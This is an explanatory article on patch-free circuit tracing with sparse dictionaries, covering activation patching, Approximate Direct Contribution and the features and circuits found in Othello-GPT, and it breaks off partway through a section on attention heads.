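# Patch-free circuit tracing with sparse dictionaries in Othello-GPT and GPT-2

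## Transformers, sparse dictionaries and the problem with patching

Patch-free circuit tracing explains why an internal feature of a transformer became active on a particular input. It splits the feature's activation into a sum of contributions from earlier features, using only values from a single ordinary run of the model. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow. He, Ge and colleagues on the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University introduced it in February 2024 in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they traced features through Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In May 2024 the team extended the approach to GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, using transcoders, which are sparse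 dictionaries that stand in for some of the model's layers.

The established alternative to patch-free tracing was activation patching, in which a researcher overwrites some of the model's internal activations, reruns the model and measures what changes. The case for replacing patching depends on how the outputs of a transformer's parts are added together and on what a dictionary feature is, so this section explains those first.

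### What a transformer adds up

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (Othello-GPT reads moves instead.) An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, and that vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. The layers come in blocks of two, an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). If $z^l$ is the residual stream after block $l$, and $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the outputs of the block's two layers, then

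$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l.$$

Each layer can only add to the stream, so the final vector is the embedding plus the output of every layer. To cancel something already in the stream, a layer must add its negative. An unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Each layer reads the stream through a linear map and writes to it by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that one can therefore multiply the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a later one to get the strength of the direct connection between them, however many layers lie in between.

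Attention layers move information between token positions. Each contains several heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs separately. Up to a scaling constant, a head's output at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j\right),$$

where $x_j$ is the vector the head reads at position $j$. The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, the linear part that fixes what the head copies from one token to another. The product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ is the QK circuit, which fixes how strongly one token attends to another. The attention pattern $A$ depends on the input in a nonlinear way because of the softmax. But suppose one records the pattern during a run and then holds it fixed. What remains of the head is linear, and each term in the sum is the contribution of one token.

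The MLP processes each position separately. It computes $m(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where $\phi$ is an activation function applied to each hidden unit, or neuron. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged; GPT-2 uses a smoother function called GELU. Because these functions are nonlinear, the effects of earlier components on the MLP's output don't simply add up. Suppose one component adds 3 to a ReLU neuron's input and another subtracts 2. The neuron outputs 1, but passing the two contributions through the ReLU separately would give 3 and 0, which sum to 3, so there is no obvious way to divide the real output between them. Elhage and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by studying transformers without MLPs. They called this a major weakness of their work, since MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's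 parameters.

LayerNorm also makes it harder to trace contributions linearly. Each time a layer reads the stream, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. Only the division causes the difficulty. He and colleagues handled it in the usual way, by recording the standard deviation during the run and treating it as a constant. This makes LayerNorm a linear map plus a constant without changing its output for that input. However, the resulting contributions describe only that run and do not predict what would happen if the vector's size changed.

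### Why neurons are hard to read, and what a dictionary does about it

Most neurons don't stand for one thing, which makes interpretation much harder. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other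 three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more of them, no longer at right angles. This overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. But rare features are seldom active together, and a ReLU with a negative bias can filter out faint noise. The researchers wrote that it was very unclear how far this carries over to large models.

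A neuron can be ambiguous even without overlap. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single neuron that either fires or does not, and four equally common features that never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron fires for either of two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the ambiguous neuron. This argument and failed attempts to train cleaner models led the group to leave the model as it is and decompose its activations afterwards.

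Their tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a dictionary that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few active features. For an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ it computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d,$$

and training minimises the average over many vectors of

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1 .$$

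The encoder $W_e$ produces the feature activations $\mathbf{f}$. Each column of the decoder $W_d$ is a unit vector giving the direction of one dictionary feature. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations, which discourages features from activating. In the run they studied most closely, Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors and decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features.

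A made-up example with two dimensions and three features shows what the penalty does. Let the feature directions be $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$, let the encoder use the same three directions with a bias of $-0.5$ each, and set $\mathbf{b}_d = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$. The input $\mathbf{x} = (3, 0.4)$ gives pre-activations of 2.5, $-0.1$ and $-2.62$. The ReLU sets the last two to zero, so the reconstruction is $(2.5, 0)$. The squared error is 0.41 and the penalty is 2.5, for a total of 2.91. A perfect reconstruction would need the first two features at 3 and 0.4, which gives no error but a penalty of 3.4, so the sparse reconstruction has the lower total. However, it understates the main feature and leaves a remainder of $(0.5, 0.4)$ that no feature accounts for. Any circuit built from SAE features has to handle that remainder.

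Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic about whether models are really composed of such features or just conveniently described that way after the fact.

### Activation patching and its faults

A circuit is a subnetwork of a model's computation graph that implements a specified behaviour. It describes how the model arrives at the representations that features describe. In the standard example, GPT-2 Small tends to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a group of attention heads. Among these, the name movers attend to the right name and copy it to the output, and the earlier S-inhibition heads largely determine what the name movers do.

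Activation patching is the main way of finding such heads. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its internal activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the stored one.

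If "Paris" comes out of the third run and not the second, the component probably matters. A finer measure uses the logit difference $\mathrm{LD}$, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and scores the component as

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

which is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it restored the clean behaviour in full. Ablation is the blunter relative of this technique: it knocks a component out of a normal run. Practice varies a lot. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, list studies that add noise, studies that substitute zeros and studies that substitute averages, and report no consensus among them.

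He and colleagues criticized patching for three faults that were well known by early 2024. The most obvious is the amount of computation it needs. Each component requires its own rerun, so finding one relevant neuron among 1,000 takes 1,000 forward passes for a single prompt (Anthropic, *Circuits Updates*, 2024). A circuit also includes edges, the connections between components. If each of $n$ components might influence each of the others, the number of tests grows with $n^2$. This is manageable for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small.

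Patching can also push the model into states that never occur in normal use, but the evidence for this concerns noise, and by extension crude ablations, rather than patching in general. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts either by adding heavy Gaussian noise to the embeddings of key tokens or by swapping those tokens for similar ones. When they looked for the MLP layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping did. On the John-and-Mary task, the name movers normally place 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Under noise they placed 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other, which suggests that the noise had damaged the mechanism as well as removing information. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only about half of the model's preference for the right name (0.49 on the scale above), compared with all of it (1.04) when tokens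 were swapped. Zhang and Nanda called even this evidence tentative, and they recommended swapped prompts because these avoid the problem.

The third fault is self-repair, in which later components compensate when an earlier one is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured it in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when one ablates the layer and lets the rest of the model recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation should disrupt later layers too. In one example, ablating attention layer 18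 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that had contributed 2.0 would appear, under ablation, to have contributed 0.6.

This model shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier work had blamed. Dropout randomly switches units off during training. According to Anthropic's summary of a study by Rushing and Nanda, LayerNorm explains roughly 30% of self-repair on the 2% of tokens where direct effects are largest. When several components push towards the same token, removing one shrinks the residual stream without changing its direction much. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, so the remaining contributions grow.

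Redundancy causes a similar problem even without repair. If either A or B is enough to produce a behaviour and both are present, ablating only one changes nothing, as the Alignment Forum post *how to think about activation patching* notes.

The total effect measured by patching is the right quantity for determining whether an output would survive without a given layer. However, it is a poor guide to whether that layer helped produce the output in the intact model, which is the question a patch-free method addresses. Reading contributions off an unmodified run triggers no repair, but it also does not show what the model would do if a contribution were removed.

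A faster approximation of activation patching, called attribution patching, already existed. It estimates the effect of each patch by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation. It scores every component with two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas activation patching needs a rerun for each. The estimates can be rough. In one comparison on connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak correlation with actual patching ($R^2 = 0.27$). Even so, the sparse feature circuits method later built on attribution patching in 2024.

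Dictionaries greatly increase the number of reruns that patching requires. He et al. counted about 1,000 active features in each residual stream of Othello-GPT, a model with only 1.2 million parameters. Patching would take some 1,000 reruns to test which of those features caused a single later one, and a million to do the same for 1,000 later features, all for one position in one game. Language models have larger dictionaries and more layers, so finding which features cause which by patching would take even more reruns.

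## February 2024: how features were traced in Othello-GPT without patching

The February 2024 method used only ordinary sparse autoencoders. Without transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, He and colleagues had to trace features through the original nonlinear MLPs, which they could do only approximately. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) added transcoders in their later work on GPT-2 Small, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*.

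A trace starts with one ordinary run of the model, which records the output of every module (attention layer or MLP), the attention patterns and the LayerNorm standard deviations. SAEs then turn the module outputs into features. The next step is to pick a target, which can be a logit, a feature or an attention score, and calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to it. The largest contributors become the next targets, and so on down to the embedding.

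### Where the dictionaries go

He and colleagues argued for putting dictionaries on everything that writes to the residual stream, namely the embedding, the output of each attention layer and the output of each MLP. Since the stream is the sum of these outputs, the features of all earlier modules together make up the input to any later one:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_{m}\sum_{k} f^{m}_{k}\,\mathbf{d}^{m}_{k}.$$

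Here $m$ runs over the earlier modules, $f^m_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ in module $m$'s dictionary, and $\mathbf{d}^m_k$ is its direction. The two sides are only approximately equal because each dictionary leaves a reconstruction error. The sum also omits some constants, chiefly the decoder bias that each dictionary adds to every reconstruction. These constants usually contribute little, but they reappear below in a case where the method fails.

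Most earlier work had trained dictionaries on the residual stream or on the hidden layer of an MLP. A single dictionary for the whole stream must represent activations whose distribution shifts from layer to layer. Separate dictionaries at each depth avoid that problem, but they use different sets of features for the stream before and after a module, so subtracting one description from the other doesn't show what the module added.

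He and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the module outputs, with 1,024 features each, rather than on the MLP's hidden layer, partly because of size. Othello-GPT has a stream of 128 dimensions and 512 neurons in each MLP, so a dictionary for the hidden layer would need inputs four times as wide. With four times as many features to match, it would have 16 times as many parameters. Some of those features might also do nothing, because the MLP's output matrix maps 512 dimensions to 128. It therefore discards at least 384 dimensions, and a feature pointing in a discarded direction never reaches the rest of the model.

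This choice causes problems in larger models, because each dictionary's reconstruction error goes into the sum and the errors accumulate with depth. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tried dictionaries on module outputs in Anthropic's models and found that error terms dominated the attributions. They went back to dictionaries on the residual stream, although this made their attributions through MLPs nonlinear. The problem hardly arose in Othello-GPT, because its dictionaries reconstructed the outputs almost perfectly.

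### Tracing through attention

Take a feature $Y$ in the dictionary of an attention layer's output. Its pre-activation, the value before the dictionary's ReLU, is a linear function of that output. The output is itself linear in what the heads read, provided that one holds the attention pattern at its recorded values. Substituting the sum of features for the heads' input gives

$$\tilde f_{Y,i} \;\approx\; \sum_{h}\sum_{j\le i}\sum_{k} A^{h}_{ij}\; f_{k,j}\;\mathbf{w}_Y W^{h}_O W^{h}_V\,\mathbf{d}_k \;+\; b_Y,$$

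where $\mathbf{w}_Y$ is the row of the encoder that detects $Y$, $b_Y$ is a constant, $h$ runs over heads, $j$ over token positions and $k$ over all the features of earlier modules. Each term is the direct contribution of one feature, at one position, through one head.

Suppose an upstream feature has an activation of 4 on an earlier move. One head gives that move 0.5 of its attention, and the matrix product $\mathbf{w}_Y W_O W_V \mathbf{d}_k$ for that head is 0.6. The feature then contributes $0.5 \times 4 \times 0.6 = 1.2$ through this head. If another head gives the same move 0.1 of its attention and has a product of $-1$, the feature contributes $-0.4$ through that head, for a total of 0.8. Negative terms are common in such sums, so a single contributor can account for more than 100% of the target.

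A feature that mattered only because it drew a head's attention to the right move gets no credit in this calculation, since the pattern $A$ is a constant in it. To find such features one has to trace the attention score separately. Before the softmax, a head's score for position $j$ as seen from position $i$ is a product of the two positions' vectors, and both vectors are sums of features. Multiplying out gives

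$$s_{ij} \;\approx\; \sum_{p}\sum_{q} f_{p,i}\, f_{q,j}\;\mathbf{d}_p^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, \mathbf{d}_q .$$

The score is therefore a sum over pairs of features, one from the attending position and one from the position it attends to. With about 1,000 active features at each position, there are about a million pairs, but each requires only one multiplication once the matrix product is computed. He et al. used the pairs that contributed most to explain why some heads attend only to the opponent's moves.

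The sum does not explain the attention itself. The softmax turns scores into attention by comparing them, so the same score can produce very different amounts of attention. With two positions, a score of 2 gets half of the attention if the other position also scores 2, and 88% if the other scores 0. A large term can also have no effect on attention. If a pair of features adds 5 to the score of every position, the softmax cancels that addition, yet the pair would appear near the top of a list of contributors to any one score. Subtracting the average score of the other positions would remove such shared terms and keep the sum linear. He and colleagues decomposed each score on its own and acknowledged that they had not explained the scores' relative strengths.

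Later work has partly closed this gap. Kamath and colleagues used the same split into pairs in a much larger model, and they too noted that it does not directly explain the competition between positions. A person can look through the scores of the losing positions for features that pushed attention away from them, but the group had no automatic way to find the important ones. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, instead looked for low-dimensional features that models write into tokens and that cause heads to attend to them.

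### Holding LayerNorm fixed

The formulas above also rely on the fixed LayerNorm standard deviation described in the previous section. If $s$ is that recorded value, each piece $\mathbf{v}$ of the stream passes through separately as

$$\mathbf{v} \;\mapsto\; \boldsymbol\gamma \odot \frac{\mathbf{v}-\bar v}{s},$$

where $\bar v$ is the mean of the piece's entries, $\boldsymbol\gamma$ holds the learned weights and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The learned bias is one more constant. Fixing the deviation was not a new idea: *XAI for Transformers* (2022) had already held both the attention weights and the LayerNorm factor constant in order to attribute a transformer's predictions to its inputs.

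Holding the standard deviation fixed can assign part of LayerNorm's output to a feature even when removing that feature would leave the output unchanged. For example, suppose the stream is $(4, -4)$, the sum of $(3, -3)$ from feature A and $(1, -1)$ from feature B. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 4, so LayerNorm without learned weights outputs $(1, -1)$. The fixed-deviation rule assigns three quarters of this output to A and one quarter to B. Without B, the stream would be $(3, -3)$ and its standard deviation would be 3, so LayerNorm would still output $(1, -1)$.

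The gap is large in GPT-2 Small. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured it for the model's attention heads on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They compared two estimates of each head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. The first used the recorded standard deviation. For the second, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and let LayerNorm recompute the standard deviation. On average, the estimates differed by 49% of the size of the second. The difference was zero in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm.

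Baroni and colleagues did not test dictionary features, which are smaller pieces than whole heads, but there is little reason to expect smaller pieces to avoid the error. Even a tiny vector changes the length of the residual stream in proportion to how closely the two align, so the relative error doesn't vanish as the piece shrinks.

### Approximate Direct Contribution

MLPs are harder, because their neurons are nonlinear even after one fixes everything outside them. He and colleagues started from the fact that the common activation functions have the form $\phi(u) = u\,\sigma(u)$, where $u$ is the neuron's input and $\sigma(u)$ acts as a gate. For ReLU the gate is 1 when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. For GELU it slides smoothly between 0 and 1. If one records the gates during the run and holds them there, what is left is linear. The Approximate Direct Contribution (ADC) of an upstream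 feature $k$ to an MLP feature $Y$ is

$$\mathrm{ADC}(k) \;=\; \mathbf{w}_Y W_{\text{out}}\Big[\big(W_{\text{in}}\, f_k \mathbf{d}_k\big)\odot \sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}\,\mathbf{x}\big)\Big].$$

The first factor in the brackets is feature $k$'s own contribution to each neuron. The second is the set of gates, which depends on the full input $\mathbf{x}$ and is the same for every feature.

A ReLU neuron with an output weight of 1 might receive 2 from feature A and $-0.5$ from feature B. Its total input is 1.5, so the gate is open, and ADC assigns the full 2 to A and $-0.5$ to B. These sum to 1.5, the neuron's output. The same method works for GELU, where the gate at 1.5 is about 0.93. The contributions are then 1.87 and $-0.47$, which sum to the true output of 1.40. Multiplying each input by the gradient would give 2.26 and $-0.56$, which sum to 1.69, because the gradient also includes how the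 gate changes with the input.

The scores therefore add up to the total, apart from the dictionaries' own errors, but the way ADC divides that total between features is approximate. Removing B from the ReLU neuron would raise its output from 1.5 to 2, which matches B's score of $-0.5$. Removing A would leave an input of $-0.5$, which the ReLU sets to 0, so the output would fall by 1.5, while A's score is 2.

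ADC does well when a neuron activates only if several inputs are present together. For inputs that are 0 or 1, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ computes "and". When both inputs are 1, the ReLU is active, and ADC assigns 1 to $a$, 1 to $b$ and $-1$ to the bias. The scores for $a$ and $b$ match the effect of removing either input, which lowers the output from 1 to 0. In Othello-GPT, He and colleagues found a circuit of this kind, in which an early MLP detects that a move has flipped a piece.

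A later method provides some evidence that holding gates fixed works in language models. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) modifies attribution patching by replacing its gradients with coefficients that hold the gates, the attention patterns and the LayerNorm scale constant. On 100 pairs of prompts from the John-and-Mary task, its scores for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with those of activation patching, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. Holding the LayerNorm scale constant probably doesn't explain much of that improvement, since Baroni and colleagues found that attribution patching became no more accurate in models without LayerNorm. The result supports ADC only indirectly, because RelP scores the difference between two prompts for whole layers, while ADC splits up a single run among dictionary features.

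### Neurons that ADC cannot see

A feature can also raise a target by switching off a neuron that was lowering it. For example, a ReLU neuron with a bias of 1 and an output weight of $-1$ lowers the target by 1 when it has no other input. If a feature adds $-2$ to the neuron's input, the input becomes $-1$, the output becomes 0, and the target rises by 1. But ADC assigns the feature a contribution of zero, because it multiplies the feature's $-2$ by the neuron's gate, which is now 0.

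If the feature had sent $-0.5$, the gate would have stayed open and ADC would have given the correct $+0.5$. The score rises towards 1 as the input approaches $-1$, then drops abruptly to 0 at $-1$. With GELU the failure is less severe because the gate never closes completely. An input of $-2$ still has a true effect of 1, and ADC gives about 0.32.

He and colleagues identified this weakness themselves but argued that it is limited. Switching off a neuron that suppresses the target only removes a negative contribution, so without any positive contributions the target can rise only as far as the bias terms allow. A strongly active feature therefore needs some positive contribution, which ADC detects. They also reported that most of the MLP features they examined had interpretable contributors, with little of the activation attributed to the decoder biases.

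An "or" gate runs into the same problem, with two features sharing the responsibility. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives the construction

$$c = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b),$$

which equals 1 if either input is 1 and 0 if both are 0. When $a = b = 1$, the neuron's input is $-1$ and its gate is closed. ADC therefore assigns nothing to $a$ or $b$, and the whole output goes to the constant 1. Yet the output would be 0 if both inputs were absent. Removing one at a time does not help: with $a$ gone the neuron's input is 0, its output is still 0, and $c$ is still 1.

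He and colleagues may have found a real case in L4M319, which is feature 319 in the dictionary for the MLP output of layer 4 (counting from 0). Its main contributors under ADC were two constants, the decoder biases of the attention dictionary in layer 4 and the MLP dictionary in layer 3. They conjectured that a neuron was implementing an "or" gate. Their explanation is missing a step, because a neuron whose gate is closed passes no credit to upstream biases either. The credit must have come through other neurons, whose gates were open. Perhaps the biases kept those neurons active, and they supplied the constant while the "or" neuron was inactive, but any inactive neuron with a negative weight would produce much the same result. In practice, a large share of credit for the biases is a warning that ADC has missed something.

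He and colleagues added that patching can't identify both inputs of an "or" gate either. That is true of noising, which puts corrupted activations into a clean run, but not of denoising, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish the two in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In a corrupted run with $a = b = 0$, the gate's output is 0. Restoring either input alone brings the output to 1, so denoising finds both. The three-run recipe in the previous section, with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, is a form of denoising. But denoising misses the inputs of "and" gates, because restoring one input does nothing without the other. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, proved both limitations and recommended combining the two methods.

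Like noising, ADC therefore handles "and" gates well and misses "or" gates. When Chen and colleagues separated the gates in language-model circuits, they found that "or" gates typically joined several backup paths for the same function. These redundant components make ablation misleading, and a patch-free trace does not automatically recover them when the redundancy is inside an MLP.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) had already proposed a remedy in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. They used the same saturated network to show why gradients fail, and proposed measuring every neuron against its value on a reference input. With a reference of $a = b = 0$, the neuron's output falls from 1 to 0 and $c$ rises from 0 to 1. Their rule for single neurons divides this change in proportion to the inputs, so $a$ and $b$ get 0.5 each. The same rule gives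 the silencing feature in the earlier example its full $+1$. Unlike ADC, this method requires choosing a reference, which affects the result, and Shrikumar and colleagues wrote that a good choice relies on knowledge of the domain. The OpenMOSS team later took a different approach and replaced the MLP with a transcoder, whose features have no layer of hidden neurons between them and the input.

### Cost, and agreement with direct patching

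He and colleagues presented efficiency as one of the method's main advantages. How large it is depends on which kind of patching one compares it with. In causal patching, one removes an upstream feature and recomputes everything after it until the target. In direct patching, one leaves all the other features as they were and reruns only the target's own module with that one feature left out. He and colleagues compared the costs of explaining a single target that has $n$ upstream features:

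| Method | Cost for one target | Out of distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal patching | $O(n)$ runs of the model | Yes |
| Direct patching | $O(n)$ runs of one module | Yes |
| Patch-free tracing | $O(n)$ runs of one module | No |

Tracing takes less compute than causal patching, but the same order of compute as direct patching. The difference from causal patching is that between running a whole model and running one of its modules. Othello-GPT has 12 modules, so tracing reduces compute by very roughly a factor of 12, and this factor doesn't grow with the number of features. The quadratic growth mentioned in the previous section comes from explaining $n$ targets instead of one, which multiplies every row of the table by $n$, including the last.

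In one respect, the table understates the method's efficiency relative to direct patching. Once the gates are fixed, one can multiply $\mathbf{w}_Y W_{\text{out}}$, the gates and $W_{\text{in}}$ together once, and each upstream feature then needs only a dot product rather than a run of the module. Direct patching has no such shortcut through an MLP, because each removal can change the gates. But the table also omits attribution patching, whose number of passes does not depend on $n$. For ReLU neurons, ADC is the same as multiplying a feature's activation by the gradient through the module. He and colleagues did not claim "overwhelming superiority" over patching, and recommended their method as an efficient alternative to ablating features.

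They also checked whether ADC picks out the same features as direct patching. They drew 10 random games and, for each game, took the three most active features in each of the six MLP layers, 180 in all. For each feature, they listed the five most important upstream features according to each method. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.68. Two lists of five that share four features score 0.67, so the methods typically agreed on about four out of five. With hundreds of candidates for each list, chance would produce almost no overlap.

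This is decent evidence that ADC finds the main direct contributors to strongly active features. It is weaker evidence for less active ones, since He and colleagues argue that strong activation requires the kind of contribution that ADC can detect. The test also compares only which features made the top five, so the sizes of the contributions could still be quite inaccurate. And it can't reveal the "or" gates that ADC misses, because direct patching removes one feature at a time and misses them too.

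## What the Othello-GPT circuits showed and how far to trust them

The overlap with direct patching suggests that ADC usually picks the right contributors, but it doesn't show that the resulting circuits explain anything. Othello is good for checking this because its rules determine what a correct circuit has to compute.

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing pieces on an 8×8 board. Each new piece must enclose a straight line of the opponent's pieces between itself and another piece of its own colour, and the enclosed pieces then change colour. Othello-GPT receives only the list of squares played so far, not the board or the rules, and predicts a legal next move. It trains on synthetic games, so it learns which moves are legal but no tactics.

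### What was already known about the model

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced Othello-GPT in *Emergent World Representations* to find out whether the model forms an internal representation of the board. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a given fact from a model's activations. Nonlinear probes recovered the state of each square (black, white or empty) with high accuracy, while linear probes did poorly. In some situations, editing the activations to represent a different board changed the predicted moves.

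The earlier linear probes failed because of how the squares were labeled, so their failure does not contradict dictionary learning's assumption that features are directions. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes work if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player at each move. A square is black if it is "mine" and the player is Black, or "yours" and the player is White. The color is therefore an exclusive "or" of two facts, which a linear probe cannot compute from the facts themselves. With the relative labels, the accuracy of linear probes rose from 90.8% at the first layer of an eight-layer model to 99.5% at the last, according to Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. Nanda and colleagues also controlled the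 model's moves by adding vectors along their probes' directions.

A probe finds only the information a researcher has decided to look for, and it doesn't show how the model computed that information. He et al. used dictionaries to address the first limitation and tracing to address the second. They trained a smaller Othello-GPT, with six layers instead of eight and a width of 128, on about a billion games. They left out dropout because it encourages redundancy. The model reached 99.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% for the original.

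### The features

To interpret a feature, He et al. collected the 2,048 positions, out of 1.2 million, that activated it most and plotted statistics such as the current move, the pieces on each square and the legal moves. For example, the current move was f-1 in all the top positions for L0A622 (layer 0, attention, feature 622). They found four main kinds of feature. In the examples below, rows run from a to h and columns from 0 to 7, and an "own" piece belongs to the player who has just moved.

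| Kind | Where it appears | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current move | Layer 0, and the MLPs of layers 1 to 3 | L0A53: the move is g-3 |
| Board state | Attention in layer 1 to the MLP in layer 4 | L1M158: e-2 holds an own piece |
| Empty cell | Attention in layer 5 | L5A336: c-3 is empty |
| Legal move | MLP in layer 5 | L5M733: b-3 is legal |

Some features combine two facts. L0M205, for instance, responds when the current move is c-1 and flips the piece diagonally above it to the right. The legal-move features contribute directly to the logits of their squares.

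He et al. reported that the dictionaries found every type of feature known from probing, without labels. This is weaker than finding every feature, because one "own piece" feature is enough to count that type as found, even if the dictionary has none for most squares.

### Combining the board from several moves

The most detailed circuit comes from the eighth move of one randomly chosen game. White had played d-2 on move 6, Black had answered with c-3, and White then played b-4. These squares lie on a diagonal, so White's last move flipped c-3. (One caption in the paper places all three squares a column lower.)

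He and colleagues traced L2A474, the most active feature in layer 2's attention dictionary at that point, which represents the state of six squares. Its three largest contributors came from three different moves:

- L1M179, at move 6, represents d-2 as an own piece. White made moves 6 and 8, so the label is still correct at move 8.
- L1M755, at move 7, represents c-2, d-3 and e-4 as own pieces. Black made move 7, so at move 8 these squares belong to the opponent.
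- L1M379, at move 8, represents c-3 and d-4 as own pieces, which already takes the flip into account.

Head 5 carried the contributions from White's two moves, and head 2 carried the contribution from Black's move. From the heads' attention patterns, He and colleagues conjectured that head 5 attends to the player's own moves and head 2 to the opponent's. This division would be useful because "mine" at an opponent's move has to become "yours" at the current one. A head that attends only to the opponent's moves can make this change with a fixed OV matrix, but a head that attended to both players' moves would sometimes get it wrong.

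For each contributor, the main head accounted for 110%, 105% or 113% of the contribution that passed through attention, so a single head was almost entirely responsible for moving each piece of information. The shares exceed 100% because the other heads' small contributions were negative on balance.

He and colleagues reported that the three contributors account for only a small proportion of L2A474's activation. Most of the other contributors had the same or similar meanings, which the researchers attributed to redundancy among features. If so, the circuit correctly shows what kind of information L2A474 depends on but leaves out most of the features that supply it.

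Even this partial circuit helps explain how a shallow model can keep track of a long game. As Anthropic noted in its March 2024 *Circuits Updates*, the obvious algorithm plays through the game one move at a time, so computing the board after $N$ moves takes $N$ steps. A transformer with $L$ layers has only about $2L$ sequential steps, or 12 in this model, while a game can last 60 moves. In the circuit, the model computes partial descriptions of the board at moves 6, 7 and 8 in parallel by the end of layer 1. Layer 2 then combines these descriptions, so the model doesn't have to finish the board for one move before it starts on the next.

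This approach can also copy outdated information. At move 7, c-3 belonged to Black, and a head that copied this to move 8 would contradict the flip. He and colleagues suggested that more recent features usually outweigh the outdated information, and that some of the model's illegal moves might occur when they don't. They left this idea for future work.

### A head that attends to the opponent's moves

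Head 0 in layer 1 attends to the opponent's moves. To explain this, He and colleagues decomposed the attention score from a black move to the white move just before it. The largest terms paired features for the colour of one move with features for the colour of the other. At the white move these were the position embedding, L0M847 and L0A659, and at the black move they were L0A195 and the position embedding. The position embedding, a vector that encodes a token's place in the sequence, carries information about colour because the players normally alternate.

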